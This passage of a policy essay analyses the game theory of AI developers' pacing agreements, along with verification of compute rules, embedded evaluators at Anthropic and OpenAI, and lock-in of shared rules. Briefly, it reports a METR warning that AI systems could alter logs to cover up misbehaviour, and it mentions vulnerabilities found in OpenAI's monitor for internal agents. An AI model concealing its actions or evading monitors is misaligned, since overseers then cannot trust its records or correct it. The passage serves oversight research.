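"Impossible" means that even certain detection would not deter a developer from breaking the agreement, because it would keep what it gained before the others could react. The faster they react, the smaller that gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a related argument about treaties between states. If a treaty only verifies compliance, either side can break it suddenly, but the other can respond at once, so a defector would struggle to build a large lead.

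### A race that may soon end

People usually discount the future because they would rather have money now than later. Developers in a race also discount it because the race may end. Once one developer has a decisive lead, its rivals can no longer punish it by racing too.

Suppose developers discount ordinary earnings at 0.95 a quarter, and one of them might also win outright in any quarter. The effective discount factor is 0.95 times the chance that nobody wins. If the chance of a win is 5%, the factor is about 0.9 and the probability of detection again has to be 11%. If the chance is 30%, the factor falls to 0.67 and the probability of detection has to reach 50%. If the chance is 50%, even certain detection is not enough. An agreement between two companies can therefore stop working because they now think a win is near, even if they are as patient as ever.

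As a rule of thumb, with these payoffs, the average time to discover a violation must not exceed the average time left in the race for the agreement to hold. If a developer gains more from cheating than it loses from the agreement's collapse, violations must be discovered proportionately sooner. Cheating may also make the cheater more likely to win, which raises *d* and lowers δ.

The same threshold affects simulations in which AI agents learn to play such games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the discount factor in an experiment's configuration file determines whether cooperation is an equilibrium. Defection at a discount factor of 0.4 therefore does not show that the agents are bad at cooperating.

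### False alarms

When a developer releases a surprisingly strong model, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it broke the agreement or one of its researchers had a good idea. An honest developer can therefore come under suspicion, a possibility the discussion so far has left out.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses this problem for a cartel whose members agree to limit output. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price means that someone overproduced or that customers wanted less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all produce at the competitive level for a fixed time, then go back to limiting output.

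In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this, so when the price falls below the trigger, they all know that demand was weak. They still have to go through with the price war, because if they forgave low prices, overproducing would become profitable and the agreement would stop being self-enforcing.

These breakdowns can be expensive. In Green and Porter's example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in a normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks, so the cartel has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in price wars. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. Recurrent price wars may be part of how a working cartel deters its members from cheating, although observers had usually taken them as a sign that the cartel was failing.

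False alarms also raise the detection rate that inspection must achieve. Let *f* be the chance that the agreement collapses in a period when both developers comply. With the payoffs above, the condition becomes *q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2*f*, so each additional percentage point of false alarms requires two more points of detection. Demanding stronger evidence before reacting lowers *f* but also lets more real violations pass, so it helps only if *q* falls by less than twice as much as *f*.

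| Case, with δ = 0.9 | Detection needed | Average payoff per period |
|---|---|---|
| No false alarms | 11% | 3.00 |
| 5% false alarms, permanent collapse | 21% | 2.38 |
| 5% false alarms, ten-period breakdown | 27% | 2.55 |

A temporary breakdown of the agreement wastes less than a permanent one, but it deters cheating less, so inspectors have to catch more violations. The best scheme can be simple. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) showed that in Green and Porter's setting, among arrangements that treat all firms alike, some of the best use only two levels of output.

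The firms in the cartel all see the same price, so they agree on when a price war starts and ends, but AI developers have no common signal of whether their rivals are complying. A price war also costs the firms only money, and they can return to where they were afterward. If AI developers raced for ten weeks and one of them used the time to build a much stronger model, the developers could not return to their earlier positions.

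### What inspection gives away

Better inspection would reduce both missed violations and false alarms, yet rivals often refuse it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle is that an inspector who can see enough to confirm compliance may also see things that would help the other side win a conflict. They consider this a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of seeing weapons or the expense of inspectors.

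In their model, one state can secretly try to build arms and another can monitor it. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency.** The monitoring side must be likely enough to detect cheating that the other side is better off complying.
- **Security.** Monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both sides would save the cost of an arms race. If inspection revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The two sides could then allow enough access to make detection certain, and detected cheating would leave each side where it would have been without a deal.

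The inspecting side becomes unreliable. In the first example, with δ at 0.8, an inspector has to catch 25% of violations. Suppose an inspection good enough to do this also reveals how the inspected company trains its models. The inspecting company might then expect to earn 3.5 a period from an open race, compared with 3 from keeping the agreement. It would leave, and the threat of the agreement collapsing would not stop it. The inspected company can foresee this and will refuse the inspection, even if it has never intended to cheat.

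Coe and Vaynman's argument rules out an agreement only if three conditions all hold: each side learns too little from public information and its own intelligence to deter cheating, any inspection thorough enough to deter it would expose too much, and the inspecting side cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns. The trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets tends to be severe when the limited activity is small, quick, spread over many sites or similar to permitted work, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. For example, a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs needs inspectors at a few large plants, while a ban on turning existing material into bombs might need them at many military bases.

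Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow its government. The United States took the obstruction as grounds for suspicion and invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count without inspectors entering naval bases. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three sets of cases make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the trade-off arose in some very costly races. The figure doesn't show how much of that spending agreements would have prevented if the trade-off had not existed.

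For AI developers, the trade-off is probably severe for some rules and mild for others. An inspector can learn when a large training run ended without learning much about how it worked. Checking whether researchers used the new model to improve its successor is harder, because the relevant records also describe the company's most valuable methods. An outside evaluator who works for no rival eases the problem if nothing leaks. Coe and Vaynman's model includes undetected cheating but no false alarms, so it may understate how much monitoring an agreement needs.

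### How assumed payoffs decide the result

Several researchers who have built formal models of AI races disagree about whether developers or countries would keep an agreement, in large part because they chose different payoffs.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two identical countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most economically and militarily important tasks. The first to succeed gets a larger prize than the second. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates is less likely than its rival to be first. If either accelerates, both suffer harm.

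Suppose the first prize is worth 100 and the second 20, and a country that keeps the normal pace while the other accelerates has a 30% chance of winning. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance from 50% to 70%, which is worth 20% of the 80-point difference between the prizes, or 16. If the shared harm is less than 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, there are two stable outcomes: both countries keep the normal pace, or both accelerate.

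Abraham and colleagues assume that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the harm caused by the first, so in their model it remains stable for both countries to race, however large the harm is. They list this among the assumptions that future work could change. If one accelerating country instead caused a harm of 20 and two caused 40, a country would lose 20 and gain 16 by accelerating, whatever its rival did. Neither would race, and they would need no agreement.

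They also repeat the game until AGI arrives, with some chance of arrival in every round. Suppose that in each round before AGI arrives, a country earns 3 if both show restraint, 5 if it races alone and 1 if both race. Suppose also that the prizes are the same as before and that a single violation ends cooperation. Restraint is then stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 61% if the shared harm is 10, or below about 27% if the harm is 2. Both figures assume that after every round, each country sees what the other did. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of punishment is useless without a way to detect violations.

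*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion from a simpler assumption, that each country's security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. Safety work slows capability down, so in this model every country does as little of it as it can. The formula has no term for a catastrophe that harms both countries, which makes racing an almost inevitable result. It describes governments that care only about their relative position, and provides no evidence that real governments do.

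### Deals that survive with little inspection

Better information about a rival can reduce the pressure to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers who may deploy AGI early because they don't know how close a rival is. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, the leader can wait and make its system safer. But a leader that learned its rival was weeks away would have more reason to hurry. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, information about rivals can increase the danger because teams that know exactly what it takes to get ahead compete harder.

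*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, asks whether a leader could offer something in return for restraint. Its model is based on the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them and received help with civilian nuclear power. In the model, two states accumulate discoveries, and at some unknown point one discovery turns out to be transformative. The winner then benefits in every later period and the loser is harmed. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both states.

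Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing.

Whether this works depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. In one example, a deal holds when the laggard is two discoveries behind. When it is one behind, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. When it is three behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share. Reducing the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 leaves no gap at which both would cooperate. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier, because they give the leader a reason to share with a rival that is further behind.

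Sharing technology with a laggard can sustain an agreement when paying it money would fail. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind every year, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the agreement.

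Stafford and Trager then considered deals in which only one side could be inspected. First they let the laggard do research in secret, though it could not openly use what it found and an accident would expose the research. The deal could still hold if transformative AI was far away or accidents were likely or severe. Next they hid the leader's discoveries from the laggard and had the leader share one discovery on a fixed schedule. This deal held for some parameter values, but it could collapse through bad luck. A leader that has discovered nothing for a long time has nothing to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating, which is the same kind of false alarm as in Green and Porter's cartel.

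The result is encouraging for countries that are far from a decisive breakthrough, but less so for the leading American developers, because the follower may be too close behind to accept such a bargain. The model also has only two players, and a leader that shares its methods with one company may find it hard to keep those methods from a third.

### Pledges, penalties and the temptation to stop checking

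Another group of models, from evolutionary game theory, does not assume that developers calculate their best strategy. Players with simple strategies meet repeatedly, and higher-earning strategies spread because other players copy them.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, use this approach for a race of about 100 rounds towards a large prize. Safe development costs more and is slower. Unsafe development can end in a disaster that wipes out the careless developer's gains. When unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the results fall into three ranges:

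| Chance of disaster | Better for the developers together | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to be safe. Those that pledge and then cheat are slowed down as a penalty, while those that never pledged go unpunished. The most successful pledgers develop safely only if their opponent has pledged too. Compared with punishing all unsafe development, this produces more safety in the middle range, where punishment is inefficient, and less interference in the low range. When punishing a cheater slows the punisher as much as the cheater, some developers pledge and then cheat.

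The results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that every violation is detected (*q* = 1). Voluntary pledges might do considerably worse if cheaters could hide. The second is that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, which is why Han and colleagues can describe unsafe development with a 30% chance of disaster as the better outcome for the group. If a disaster also harmed rivals and the public, the range in which unsafe development should go unpunished would shrink or vanish.

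*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of checking. In its model, users can pay to monitor whether an AI developer's product is safe. Safe products become widely used only when the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally. When every developer is safe, users who never check earn slightly more than those who do, so checking tends to die out. If penalties are weak, unsafe products then become profitable again. Parties to a pacing agreement could make the same mistake by cutting back inspections after several years without a violation, even though the inspections may have prevented violations.

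People in a laboratory also seem to pay more attention to each other than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The more unsafe choices a participant made, the greater the risk of losing everything at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending in each round.

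Participants did not behave measurably more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. In an analysis of 338 participants, however, an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled a participant's odds of choosing unsafely in the next round. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe play, though this result was statistically weaker. These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, so they need another test. If they hold up, a visible violation could start a race even among people who know the risk is very high. Participants saw every choice their opponent made, so the experiment does not show how they would have reacted if they had only suspected an unsafe choice.

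### A pause that becomes harder to police

The models so far treat the difficulty of inspection as constant. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a verified pause between two countries whose computing power keeps growing. A country that secretly resumes development later in the pause has more chips, so it gets ahead sooner and the other side has less time to respond. Deterring it then takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than one of the countries gains from the agreement.

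In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. Computing power doubles every six months, so after a two-year pause a secret effort could catch up in less than six months. The agreement remains worth its monitoring costs only until about month 19.

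| Change to the example | Month in which the agreement stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both sides also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |

Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause AI development from 2035 to 2040, would need the agreement to last 60 months. Neither improvement in the table is enough on its own. The problem is worse between close competitors. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

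Gan assumed how much the countries value winning, safety and monitoring, so the exact months mean little. He also counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it might expose. Including that exposure, as Coe and Vaynman do, would make the agreement end sooner. The direction of the result is more robust than the timing. If computing power grows during a pause, an agreement that fixes the amount of inspection on its first day may deter cheating at first but not later, even if neither side's intentions change.

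## What can be verified inside an AI company

In the models of cheating and detection, a violation has some assumed chance of being discovered. In practice, that chance depends on what outsiders can observe inside a company and whether it is relevant to the rule. Verification means using evidence other than a party's own word to establish whether it has complied. Most public information about frontier models still comes from the companies that build them.

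### Five kinds of rule and the evidence for each

| What the rule covers | Evidence of compliance | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a training run | Number of chips, hours they ran, job records | A run spread over several sites looks small at each one |
| What a company uses its chips for | Job logs, code, power use | Categories overlap, and the company supplies the labels |
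| Whether a company tested a model | Test records, or a repeat of the test by outsiders | The tested model may differ from the one in use, or the test may measure little |
| Whether a model took part in research | Access records, code repositories, staff interviews | Nobody agrees on how to measure a model's contribution |
| How fast capabilities rise | Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | Scores mostly cover tasks that are easy to mark |

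Training runs and tests leave records, which an inspector can compare with something physical, such as the number of chips in a building. A model's contribution to research is much harder to measure, because researchers use AI for many small tasks. Anthropic's own figures for this contribution vary greatly depending on the measure used.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. By October, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*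 METR considered these estimates very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, framing and questions of an earlier Anthropic staff survey.

METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. A rule that took effect once AI had tripled the speed of research might therefore already apply, or not yet, depending on which figure the parties used.

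The same investigation is the best test so far of whether an outsider can measure how fast capabilities rise. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall judgement was even less precise, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

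Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, which left out the newest unreleased models. METR warned that its own figure might be too high, because the scores cover tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. If developers had agreed to keep progress below 1.5 times its earlier rate, METR could not have said with confidence, after 11 weeks with internal data, whether Anthropic had broken the agreement.

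### Monitoring chips between states

The most detailed proposals for verification concern agreements between governments. They assume that a state might use all its resources to hide a violation.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They divide verification into four tasks:

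- confirm that a developer produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims;
- confirm that those models, and the data and code behind them, have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test;
- account for all the computing done at known data centres;
- make sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

They describe six layers of verification. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance alone, but several together would cover each other's weak points.

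| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Basic versions are common, but verification needs more research | States may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Needs development, but could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
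| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power use, for example, while trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Needs development, but could fit existing chips | Both sides need to trust a separate set of computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Could start soon | Loyal accomplices may stay silent |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Could start soon | People may lie successfully |
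| National intelligence | Agencies gather information through people, signals and computer networks | States already do this | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The technical layers would reveal the least to rivals. If they worked as Baker and colleagues intend, equipment would analyse the sensitive data confidentially, and inspectors would learn only whether the declared work was genuine. Interviews could reveal anything an employee knows, so Baker and colleagues want whistleblower reports to be private and narrow in scope.

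Combining weak layers can help a lot if they fail independently. If each layer had a 10% chance of detecting a violation, all six together would have a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶). That would deter cheating in many of the cases considered earlier, where a detection probability of only 11% was enough for patient developers. But the layers are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, a secret project with a few very loyal staff would weaken both interviews and whistleblowing.

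Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work through a limit on the size of training runs, which they use as a rough stand-in for danger. Inspectors would proceed in three steps:

1. **Find the chips.** Inspectors count chips at data centres or factories and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Later, chips might prove their own location by how quickly they answer servers around the world, but today's chips are not secure enough.
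2. **Set aside sites that could not support a large run.** This step is becoming harder because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.
3. **Account for the remaining computing time.** Each site keeps a register of its work, and inspectors check the register, for instance by repeating some of the work on computers that both sides trust.

The site's operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Suppose the site has 10,000 chips, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If inspectors can verify 95% of them, 1.08 million remain unexplained, too few for a forbidden run that needs 3 million. But three such sites have 3.24 million unexplained chip-hours between them, which would be enough. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 1 million, a single site is enough. An inspection standard can therefore become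 inadequate within a year, even if inspectors are just as careful.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the flow of data between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and an outside link that is fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for efficient training with other groups. This would require only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code, so the method would reveal much less than a search of the company's records.

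The main technical difficulty with safety tests is making sure that inspectors test the right model. Secure areas on chips could let both sides approve the testing code without exposing the model, and could confirm that the company later uses the model that was tested. However, current chips may not withstand an attack by a state. Researchers also don't know how to test for many of the properties that matter most, so an inspector could confirm that a model passed an agreed test without learning much about whether it was safe.

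### Sending inspectors instead

Scher and Thiergart conclude that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research before they can be used, but that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often replace the missing technology. Choussat and Khoja (2026) go much further in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. They argue that the United States and China could verify a slowdown now through "whole-lab inspection", with each country placing human inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies.

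The inspectors would work beside employees at offices and data centres. They would also have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code repositories and data on chip use. Companies already collect most of these records, and AI agents could search them for anything worth a closer look. To enforce a limit on automated AI research, inspectors would start with the jobs that used the most computing power and find out what each was for. They could also limit how long AI agents worked without supervision. To enforce rules on post-training, the phase that follows a model's initial training on text, they could measure how much a model had improved and see which skills the training data targeted.

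Inspectors inside known companies cannot see a project elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja would therefore require the few leading chip producers to hand over production and sales records. Comparing these records with the chips at declared sites would show how many were missing. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check.

The biggest drawback is that a rival country would learn almost everything about how the companies build their models. Choussat and Khoja think this would change little, because employees change jobs and discuss breakthroughs widely, and governments can steal most of the rest. If they are right, detecting cheating would expose little that a rival could not already learn.

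Anthropic's conduct suggests that it has information its rivals lack. It removed a majority of the most informative evidence from METR's public report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it has an obvious interest in saying this, but it would gain little by hiding what its rivals already knew.

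Choussat and Khoja's historical comparison is also weaker than it looks. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases without learning how to build better ones, but a rival who read an AI company's research logs could learn how to build a better model.

The disagreement over readiness is therefore largely about how much a country would have to expose. Researchers who expect years of technical work want methods that protect secrets and withstand a determined state, while Choussat and Khoja would accept the exposure to start sooner. Their approach is plausible for large projects at declared sites, where deceiving inspectors would require hundreds of people to lie consistently and many records to be falsified to match. It would be worse at detecting a small change in method that only a few people understood.

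Whole-lab inspection also depends on logs that AI systems may be able to alter. In an October publication listed in its *Updates*, METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour and that companies should protect their monitoring tools accordingly. Later that month, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents during three weeks of testing. Inspectors who relied on such a system could miss the same things the company had missed.

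### Embedded evaluators between companies

American developers monitoring each other face an easier problem in some respects. They are less likely than a state to run a large secret programme with an intelligence service's help. The more likely problem is that a company describes its research too favourably or withholds an awkward detail. Companies can also reveal much less to rivals by giving access to an independent organisation instead of a competitor's staff. But a leak could still cost them money, and they cannot use spy satellites to check each other's claims.

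Amodei presented embedded evaluators as the step that would make pacing commitments verifiable. Anthropic and OpenAI have both started such programmes since September, but the terms vary greatly between evaluators.

| Company | Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report |
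| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Test models and assess whether they behave as intended |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and escape notice |
| OpenAI | METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in its largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Look for gaps in its alignment tests after post-training |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training |

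Among outside evaluators, METR has the best access at Anthropic. Six of its employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can challenge these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

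Anthropic plans three tiers of access, with METR at the top. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. In the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The term "embedded evaluator" may therefore cover both someone who works in the office alongside the company's staff and a reviewer whose report the company can block.

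OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment requires. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. Goodfire will also publish findings, although its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

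### What the evaluators can say in public

METR's November report on Anthropic is the strongest evidence that outsiders with internal access can correct a company's account. METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" how fast development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody could have established this from the public report alone. McCandlish said the investigation began before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it, so it doesn't show how well the new programme works.

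The full report ran to about 100 pages. Because of the redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. This might still be good enough for a pacing agreement. OpenAI would not need to know how Anthropic trains its models if it trusted METR's word that Anthropic had kept to the terms. But OpenAI and every other party would have to trust METR a great deal.

METR has some claim to that trust because it relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It also works at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could apply the same definitions at each. The disadvantage is that one organisation would then hold several companies' secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

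Control over publication has been the most contentious issue. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic said the account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, and the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work.

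A company may also influence a report without changing its conclusions. OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face break-in and removed non-public data, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. The investigators said their main findings were unchanged.

The other main dispute is over assessors' contact with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of OpenAI's four assessors really seem able to talk to employees and that none can read its internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list, that no standards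 yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so that readers do not mistake silence for a clean result. This disclosure does not protect employees who want to report something without management finding out, and interviews and whistleblowing are useful for verification because of such confidential reports.

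The companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic named Faculty as its first evaluator and will pay for its work, although Anthropic already runs a joint business group with Accenture, which owns Faculty. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it. Even if Faculty's work was excellent, a rival would have good reason to discount its assurance that Anthropic was complying.

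### Checking the White House Accord

These differences in access weaken the White House Accord, which calls for outside auditors but does not specify a common auditor or a method. OpenAI says that its four assessments support its commitments under the Accord. Another signatory could presumably make the same claim after hiring one auditor for a narrow review.

An outsider could easily find out whether each company had appointed an auditor and formed a board committee. Checking whether the company's monitoring worked would be much harder, because the Accord doesn't define how well it must perform. The minimum standards due in January 2027 might do so. Until then, critics are right that nobody can verify the part of the Accord that matters most, although the audits may still uncover problems the companies would otherwise have missed.

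### Which rules are checkable today

An evaluator with METR's level of access could probably check compliance with a limit on the size of declared training runs, a requirement to run a specified test, or a waiting period that bars a new model from all AI research. METR learned roughly when Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, and the public version of its report gives the dates as July, August–September and September–October. Those dates are too vague for a rival to check a 14-day wait, so an evaluator who could see the exact dates would have to tell the other parties whether the company had complied.

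States could begin by counting chips at declared data centres if they admitted each other's inspectors. They could not yet verify what those chips were doing without exposing a lot of sensitive information or trusting equipment that nobody has tested against a serious opponent.

No one can reliably check a rule that applies only to "significant" improvements, exempts research whose purpose is safety, or limits the pace of progress. Even honest evaluators could disagree about whether a developer had broken such a rule, and each disagreement could become a false alarm. Developers who want an agreement soon will therefore tend to choose rules based on things an inspector can count, such as chips, arithmetic operations or days.

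These measurable proxies can stop tracking the danger they are meant to measure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and it attributed most of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research. If developers had agreed in 2025 to keep training compute growing no faster than before, Anthropic could have complied fully, passed every inspection and still doubled its rate of progress.

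## What lock-in is and how a shared rule becomes entrenched

People who worry about lock-in think that AI developers might keep a shared rule that no longer matches the danger, even if they know of a better rule and all prefer it. On this view, six companies with good lawyers might still fail to amend a waiting period that they all want to change.

### Lock-in, stability, commitment and path dependence

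A rule is locked in when the parties keep it despite having a better alternative, because switching is too expensive, risky or hard to agree on. Economists trace lock-in mainly to switching costs and network effects, which Farrell and Klemperer (2006) survey for markets. Switching costs are the money and effort a user must spend to change, whatever other users do. Network effects make a product more valuable when others use it too. Both apply to a coordination rule, because each developer would have to rebuild its compliance system, and a new rule does little for a developer whose rivals still follow the old one.

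Rules can last for reasons other than lock-in, though people often call any long-lasting rule locked in. Each example below fits only its own row.

| Notion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | The parties keep a rule although they have a better one | Two firms exchange orders by fax because neither will pay for a new system until the other has it |
| Stability | A good rule lasts | Surgeons wash their hands before operating |
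| Commitment | Someone makes a rule hard to change on purpose | This morning a smoker gave a friend $500, which he gets back only after a year without cigarettes |
| Path dependence | Early events shape a later outcome that could have been different | A committee starts with a limit of 30 because its chairman likes the number, and doubles it every year |

Fax was the best method available when the two firms began, so they would have chosen it however their early dealings had gone. Nobody set out to make it hard to replace. Surgeons have no better alternative to clean hands, and would have adopted handwashing from any starting point. The smoker's rule is a few hours old and still suits him. The committee's limit would be lower today if the chairman had preferred 20, but the members change it every year and could set it to anything they wanted.

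A commitment becomes lock-in when the parties find a better rule but barriers they created keep them from adopting it. Developers would probably accept some of that risk, because a pacing rule that any signatory could reopen at will would reassure nobody.

A new rule counts as better only if its advantage over the old one exceeds the losses from switching. If the advantage is worth 5 and the losses are 8, the parties are right to keep the old rule. Lock-in does harm when the parties together would gain more than they lose by switching but still don't switch.

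### The argument in premises

The case for expecting lock-in among AI developers runs as follows:

1. Rivals who cannot see each other's work choose rules that are easy to check.
2. Such rules limit a proxy, such as chips or days, and not the danger itself.
3. As the technology changes, the proxy drifts away from the danger.
4. Changing the rule takes consent that at least one party will withhold.
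5. Therefore the rule stays in force after it has stopped fitting.

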